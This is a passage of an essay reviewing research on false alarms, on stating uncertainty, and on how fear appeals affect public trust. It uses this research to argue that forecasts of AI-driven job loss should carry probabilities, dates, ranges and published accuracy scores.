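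Research on volcanoes supports the same conclusion. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting them as levels of heightened risk, as fire-danger ratings do. People also seem to forgive false alarms more readily than missed disasters. When the authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, in 1976, the feared eruption never came, but later reviewers thought the evacuation was justified. The failure to evacuate people before Colombia's Nevado del Ruiz erupted in 1985 drew lasting criticism.

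Probabilities don't always produce better decisions than plain advice. In another experiment, where players chose between a sure cost and a possible loss, probabilities were better at getting people to take precautions, while firm recommendations were better at getting them to carry on as normal. Forecasts that included both had most of the benefits of each.

### Studies that found little effect

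Other researchers doubt that false alarms matter much outside the laboratory. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern US. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of tornado warnings there predicted whether the person took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual one.

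The survey also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to shelter. Repeated disappointment can't easily explain that. Perhaps people who go to the basement every time notice more of the occasions when nothing happens. Another survey also found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio doesn't predict what residents believe about it, but does predict how they respond to warnings.

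The studies disagree partly because they measured people's behavior in different ways. In the road-salting experiment, participants saw every false alarm within a short session and bore the cost of each. A resident may sleep through a warning or count it as correct because a tornado touched down two towns away, and people vary widely in what they call a false alarm. Residents who haven't noticed the false alarms have no reason to lose trust because of them.

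Differences between counties may also be too small to matter. If most counties have false alarm ratios between, say, 65 and 85 percent, residents everywhere are used to frequent false alarms, and the experiment found that having slightly fewer false alarms made little difference.

Finally, Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while the surveys asked people what they did or would do. Survey answers can overstate how much people act, as Battiston and colleagues' petitions showed. If false alarms mainly make people hesitate for a few minutes, casualties could rise even if just as many people say they shelter.

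Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms do some harm, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. The harm should be greatest when a prediction is unqualified and its failure is easy to see. A forecast that AI will replace workers "by 2026" is both unqualified and easy to check.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Speakers often leave out their doubts because they fear that admitting them will make them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a number from an official report, such as the 1,484,000 people unemployed in the UK. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and some also read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure "could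 be somewhat higher or lower." They rated their trust from 1 to 7:

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a vague statement of doubt | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague statement lowered trust in the number by a full point. The small drop with the range in this experiment could be due to chance. Across four experiments combined, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague statement. The range had practically no effect on trust in the source.

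Some loss of trust is reasonable, since a reader who had assumed that the unemployment figure was an exact count should rely on it less after learning that it is an estimate. But the vague statement describes the same uncertainty as the range and leaves readers to guess how large the error might be. People did not take the word "estimated" as a sign of doubt, so adding it did not reduce their trust.

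Surprisingly, doubling the width of the range did not make people see the number as noticeably more uncertain, probably because they had nothing to compare the range with. A forecaster could therefore give a range so wide that it is nearly certain to be right without the audience realizing how uninformative the forecast is, although a Brier score or a similar measure would show this.

In an October 2019 experiment, the BBC's website showed readers one of three versions of a live news story, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. One version reported UK unemployment as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)." Those readers saw the figure as less certain than readers who got no range did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, so people who distrust the source might react differently.

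These were all facts about the present, and a forecast adds uncertainty about events that haven't happened. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of both. In May 2020, 2,309 UK adults saw either an estimate of the past week's Covid deaths or a forecast for the coming week of 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. People saw the forecast as more uncertain than the estimate but did not trust it less, and adding the range made no significant difference. A vague statement of doubt lowered trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76 on the same seven-point scale, but did not lower trust in the people who produced it. In the same researchers' larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range slightly lowered trust in the number and a vague statement lowered it more.

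A week is much shorter than the four-year window of Amodei's forecast, and the Covid forecasters weren't selling anything. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. But most of the studies used invented speakers, so they can't show how the public would react if the head of an AI company gave a range.

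### When doubt helps and when it hurts

Stating uncertainty has a clearer benefit after a forecast turns out wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment from November 2020, before people knew how well the Covid vaccines worked. In it, 328 UK adults imagined an announcement by a government representative. One group read that a vaccine was 60 percent effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer to 40 percent.

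The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the bad news, trust fell in both, but it fell by 0.34 standard deviations more among people who had heard the confident version. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell more. The cautious announcement limited the loss of trust even though it was also wrong, since 40 percent is outside its range. The two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the softer wording made the difference. In a separate vaccine experiment, a disappointing outcome inside the announced range also reduced confidence less. These results fit a common criticism of officials during the pandemic, reported in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), that they overstated their confidence and lost public trust when the evidence changed.

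How admitting doubt affects trust also depends on what the listener already believes. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that doubt lowers trust most when the evidence agrees with the listener. Someone who expects AI to cut jobs may see a cautious forecast as unnecessary hedging, while someone who thinks their own job is safe may find a cautious warning easier to accept than a confident one. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they gave people immigration statistics, but they grouped people by their attitude toward immigration, not by whether the number matched their expectations.

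People seem to accept one expert's uncertainty more easily than disagreement among experts. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews studies in which conflicting findings about red meat or milk made people trust scientists less or think worse of health research. This is a particular problem for forecasts of AI and jobs, because experts disagree and hiding that would be misleading. Speakers can still present the disagreement as a range, such as "most of the economists expect between 2 and 6 percent," instead of saying "some economists predict disaster and others predict nothing," which conveys only the conflict. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when people hear uncertain forecasts repeatedly over time, as they do about AI.

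### Warnings that tell people what to do

A tornado warning comes with an instruction to go to the basement, and research on frightening messages suggests that such instructions affect how people respond. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who hear a threatening message first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them, and ignore it if they decide it isn't. Those who take the threat seriously then consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they tend to act against the danger. Otherwise, they tend to control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

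In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. Some booklets also included a map showing the campus health center, the hours for vaccination and a request to plan a visit. About 28 percent of students who received these details got the shot, compared with 3 percent of those who didn't. Students given the more frightening booklets said they wanted the shot more, but were no more likely to get it. The groups with and without the details had only about 30 students each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

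A much larger review, published in 2015 by the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, supports part of this. It combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. Messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, but they had some effect even without that advice. A later review that looked only at behavior found that assuring people they were able to act made no difference, so such assurance is probably a poor substitute for suggesting a useful action.

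Warnings about AI and jobs usually leave out what people can usefully do in response. Witte's account might explain why bad news in Golin and Rauh's experiment made workers more willing to join a union but no more willing to retrain. They may have thought that a union could protect their job and doubted that a course would get them another. Witte's account also suggests that making a job-loss warning more alarming could backfire if listeners see no way to protect themselves, although Tannenbaum and colleagues found little evidence that frightening messages backfire in general.

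### Where the comparison with weather fails

Economic forecasters can't build up a record as quickly as weather forecasters. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance to some economic event every January would need 20 years to make 20 forecasts, which a rain forecaster can make in a few months. Even if the economic forecaster were perfectly calibrated, the event could easily happen anywhere from two to ten times in those 20 years by chance. Warnings of mass unemployment are rarer still, and the automation alarm of the 1960s is one of only a handful.

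People learn how far to trust the local weather forecast by seeing whether it rains. But few workers will live through more than two or three warnings of an economic transformation, and many will have forgotten who predicted what by the time the deadline passes.

Observers can also disagree about whether an economic warning came true, whereas a tornado either touches down or doesn't. If US unemployment rises to 8 percent in 2029, economists may spend years arguing over how much of the rise came from AI and how much from interest rates or a recession. They could still score a forecast of the unemployment rate, but they might never agree on how to score a forecast of unemployment "caused by AI."

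The most serious difference is that an economic warning can change whether the predicted event occurs, whereas taking shelter doesn't change a tornado's path. If Congress responds to a warning by making it expensive to replace workers, and unemployment stays low, the warning will look like a false alarm even if it was correct at the time. A warning can also help cause what it predicts. Employers who hear that AI will soon do the work of graduates may stop hiring them before it can.

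Forecasters can partly deal with this by giving two probabilities, such as a 20 percent chance of 8 percent unemployment if policy stays the same and a 10 percent chance if a particular law passes. Only one of these can be scored, because only one set of conditions will occur. Giving both is still better than giving a single number and later claiming that the warning prevented the disaster.

### What economic forecasters can borrow

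Despite these differences, a warning about AI and jobs could, like a weather forecast, give a probability, a date, a measurable outcome and a range so that people can score its accuracy. Recent forecasts about AI and jobs differ in which of these they include.

| Forecast | Probability | Date | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent | None | 2026 to 2030 | Yes |
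| McCrory: AI won't make unemployment "noticeably higher" | None | July 2027 | Partly, since "noticeably" has no number |
| Legg: "Minimal AGI" | More than 50 percent | Before 2028 | Only if people agree on a test |
| Economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*: labor force participation of 61 percent | Yes, through a range | 2030 | Yes |

Amodei's "10 to 20 percent" describes how bad things could get, but it doesn't give the probability that the outcome will fall between those limits. A useful range includes that probability. If a forecaster gives 80 percent ranges for many outcomes, about eight in ten of the outcomes should fall inside them. If only five in ten do, the forecaster was too confident.

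The public needs the published score more than any other part, and it is the part speakers control least. The next audience can use it to judge how readily the speaker warns when there is no danger. A speaker with a poor score might still be right next time, but would have to explain why.

Forecasters can also reduce the problem of rare events by forecasting smaller things that happen sooner, such as next quarter's job advertisements in exposed occupations or the share of recent graduates with jobs. Forecasting twelve such measures every quarter for three years would produce 144 forecasts. These would provide far more evidence about the forecasters' accuracy than a single forecast for 2030, although they would not count as 144 independent tests, because one recession could move all the measures together.

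Some forecasts of AI's economic effects already have most of these features. The people surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave their middle estimate for several measures in 2030 and 2050. For some, including economic growth and labor force participation, they also gave a range, with a 10 percent chance of the outcome falling below it and a 10 percent chance of it falling above. The questions came with rules for determining the answer. The economists' combined forecasts give a range of about 57 to 65 percent for labor force participation in 2030, with a median of 61. If AI progress is rapid, the range is about 53 to 64 percent.

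The researchers also compared the economists' forecast with simpler ones, much as meteorologists do. The economists expected growth of 2.5 percent a year through 2029, while eight of the nine government and private forecasts the researchers examined were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. By 2030, researchers will be able to check whether thinking hard about AI produced a more accurate forecast than the usual methods.

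The survey has weaknesses as a scoring exercise. The researchers offered prizes for the best written reasoning, not for accuracy, so respondents had less to lose by being wrong than a forecaster with a public score. They also asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and the forecasts for the two scenarios that don't happen can't be scored. They asked how six policies would change growth and participation, and those answers would help separate a failed warning from a successful one, but only if governments adopt the policies.

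Nobody can score the survey yet because its first deadline is 2030. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Murphy and colleagues described, may build up a record sooner because it surveys experts and superforecasters repeatedly over three years. According to discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a reader noticed a problem with a question about the pace of AI progress. The question asked people to predict how others would later judge that progress, but the report had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. A mistake like that in a daily rain forecast would show up in the scores within weeks, but in a forecast for 2030, someone has to find it by reading the question.
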